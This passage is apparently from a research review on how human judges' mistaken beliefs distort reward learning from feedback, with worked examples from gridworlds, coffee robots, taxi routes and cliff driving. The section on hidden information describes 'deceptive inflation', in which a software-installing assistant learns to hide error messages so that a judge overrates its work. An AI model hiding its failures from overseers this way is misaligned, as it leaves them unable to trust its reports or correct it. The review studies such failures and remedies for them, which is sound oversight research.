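Here π is the softmax version of the policy the judge has in mind. If the highest rating is 5 and the robot's three actions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 under π, the predicted rating is about 2.2. The observer looks for rewards and believed dynamics that together predict the actual ratings.

In simulations, judges wanted a robot to approach one corner of a grid and avoid another, but mistakenly thought its "up" and "down" actions were reversed. Gong and Zhang's method recovered the pattern of rewards. When the same method assumed the judges understood the robot, it inferred nearly the opposite pattern, and the distance between the inferred and true rewards rose from 12.2 to 26.7.

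The researchers also asked people to rate a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain it can use an umbrella, but then it may spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a simpler mobile one. The researchers made the humanoid less likely to spill, but participants expected the opposite. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The method inferred both this belief and this preference from the ratings, while the version that assumed correct beliefs inferred that people cared more about the mobile robot getting wet.

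This is a rare test on real judges, but it was small, with 12 valid participants per robot. The researchers had no direct measure of what people wanted, so they checked the inferences against participants' average answers to two questions asked before any rating.

Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result doesn't apply here, because the observer knows how judges turn rewards and beliefs into ratings. But the hotel guest example shows that knowing how someone plans is not enough to infer their rewards if their beliefs could be anything. Gong and Zhang accept that several combinations of rewards and beliefs may fit the same ratings, and rely on assumptions about which combinations are likely.

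### When part of the behavior is out of view

Judges may also have to guess what happened during the clip. Lang and colleagues describe an AI assistant that installs software while the judge sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −3, a failure with a hidden error −4, and no attempt 0. If half of all attempts fail, an assistant that leaves errors visible averages 1.5, and one that hides them averages 1. A judge who sees an empty log thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid an error or never tried, and so scores the log at −2. To this judge, the assistant that hides errors appears to average 2. An assistant that learns from the judge's comparisons will therefore hide its errors, unless the judge puts the chance that an empty log hides an error at more than 75%.

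Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the system looks better by making the judge overestimate it more. Distrust can cause a different problem, which they call overjustification. If successful installations normally leave no message, a suspicious judge may teach the assistant to print long logs that nobody wants. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work instead of discussing what to do next.

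They prove that if what the judge sees is fully determined by what happened, then any worse policy that standard RLHF prefers to the best one has at least one of these two faults. The theorem allows the judge to have any beliefs about what is out of view, so it should also apply to a judge who has the whole log but reads only the last page, as long as we count only that page as what the judge saw.

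An observer who knows exactly what the judge believes can infer the judge's values more accurately, but may still be unable to determine them. Suppose a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, and the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely. A score of 6 is then only the average of the judge's values for the two cases. Both might be worth 6, or success with errors hidden might be worth 20 and success without hiding −8. More comparisons of these logs would not show which pair is correct, and an assistant that wrongly learned the second pair would have a strong reason to hide errors.

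In four simulated cases, standard RLHF never found the best behavior, while an observer who knew the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback didn't determine what the judge wanted. They prove that when the feedback does determine this, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred values. This guarantee is more reassuring than Skalse and Abate's result that a slight error about one transition can ruin an inference from actions, but it weakens when the feedback only barely determines what the judge wanted.

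### Features the judge gets wrong and features the judge leaves out

Nobody could list a judge's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing beliefs by a small number of features. The judge's score for an observation o is

score(o) = Σ_ω ε(o, ω) · R(ω)

where R(ω) is how much the judge values feature ω, and ε(o, ω) is how much of it the judge believes is present. The true value of the behavior uses the same R with the amounts that are really present.

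Suppose a judge rates taxi rides by their length and the number of times the car jolts, with each minute worth −1 and each jolt −3. A ride lasts 10 minutes and has 4 jolts, but the judge notices only half of all jolts, and so rates the ride −16, of which −10 is for the length and −6 for the jolts. An observer who knows that the judge noticed only 2 jolts can infer that each is worth −3, but one who assumes the judge noticed all 4 will infer −1.5.

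If the judge always leaves jolts out, the score is −10 whatever a jolt is worth to them, and the observer learns nothing about that value. So a false belief about a feature can do less harm than leaving it out. Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the judge's values if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations the judge has believed to be present. A judge who notices jolts only on some rides can still meet this condition, provided the observer knows which rides those are.

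The observer doesn't need to know the judge's exact features. Another set works if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the judge's features allow, and if the feedback then leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models may already contain suitable features, but their work is theoretical and assumes that judges can give exact scores.

### Beliefs about what the driver can do

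A judge may know every road and still misjudge how well the driver can drive. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along the edge of a cliff and a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if the judge prefers it, a car that learns from this preference and drives badly may go over the edge.

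In this model, judges score each action by its advantage, assuming the system will then behave as they expect. The best belief for a judge to have is the one that leads to the best policy the system can learn from the available comparisons, which is usually not the belief that the system is perfect. If a judge misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the learned policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ), or 10 · δ when the discount factor γ is 0.9. This bound assumes noiseless preferences and a separate choice of action for every state.

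Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on a grid with cliffs. The agent made some share of its moves at random, and a simulated judge assumed a value for that share. The table shows the average return after training.

| Share of random moves the judge assumes | Agent: 0% | Agent: 10% | Agent: 30% | Agent: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
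| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

An accurate judge gave the best result for three of the four agents. But a belief closer to the truth wasn't always better. When half of an agent's moves were random, a judge who assumed 10% were random gave a worse result than one who assumed none were.

The paper also reports an experiment with human judges, who compared pairs of simulated driving clips, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and used only answers they gave with extreme confidence. Those who saw the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person from each group at random, about two times in three the one who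 saw the crashes would have the stronger preference for caution. Neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video.

### Whether judges simplify as the theory predicts

None of these studies tests value-guided construal on judges. Shaheen and colleagues and Dandekar and colleagues used instructions and videos to influence what participants believed. Their results show that beliefs affect judgments, but they don't show which details judges leave out when nobody prompts them.

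The theory would also need an extra assumption to cover judges, because it scores a construal by how well the resulting plan works, and a judge doesn't carry out a plan. A judge who earns the same whichever clip they choose gains nothing by keeping the closed bridge in mind. If only the judge's own gain matters, judges should use much cruder models than people who act. If judges instead imagine themselves driving, they should remember whatever a driver would need.

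Researchers could test this with the notched mazes by showing people pairs of clips, paying some of them for accurate judgments, and then testing which notches they remember. The just-in-time model instead predicts that judges will remember whatever they run into while imagining how a clip continues. If so, a judge who can see a map of the whole route might discover the closed bridge, while one who sees only the clip would not.

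### What an observer can do about it

The observer can ask judges about complete outcomes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), judges compare whole trajectories instead of short segments, partly to reduce the harm from a wrong model of the judge. In the taxi example, a judge who watches both trips to the end sees one take 19 minutes and the other 13, and prefers the ring road 95% of the time, so the judge's belief about the bridge no longer matters. If whole trips would take too long to watch, the observer can use pairs of clips that end in the same place.

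Even with complete outcomes, a judge can't detect a hidden error unless it affects something the judge can see. The judge also can't tell from a single safe trip along the cliff how often the same car would go over the edge.

Telling the judge that the bridge is closed solves the problem at once, but only if the observer realizes that the judge thinks it is open. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about a system's known limitations and periodically showing them its current behavior during training. They warn that the examples must be representative, because someone could steer the judges toward a desired answer by showing only the good drives. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few judgments based on full information, which are harder to collect, with many easier ones based on partial information. They also suggest letting judges question the system about what it did, which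 helps only if its answers are accurate.

Modeling the judge's beliefs takes none of the judge's time, but it requires the most assumptions. An observer could make fewer assumptions by measuring the beliefs separately, much as Reddy and colleagues estimated people's internal dynamics from tasks with known goals. For example, the observer could ask the judge which of the two taxis will reach the station first. The answer doesn't depend on what the judge wants, so a judge who picks the taxi on Bridge Street probably thinks the bridge is open.

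The choice between these remedies is hardest when the judge lacks the skill to evaluate what they see. Lang and Forré mention someone who reads an entire attempted proof and can't tell whether it is correct. Showing this judge more won't help, because they have already seen the whole proof. If a computer can check the proof, the observer can tell the judge the result. Otherwise the observer has to work out what the judge believed about the proof, and treat their approval as approval of the proof as they understood it.
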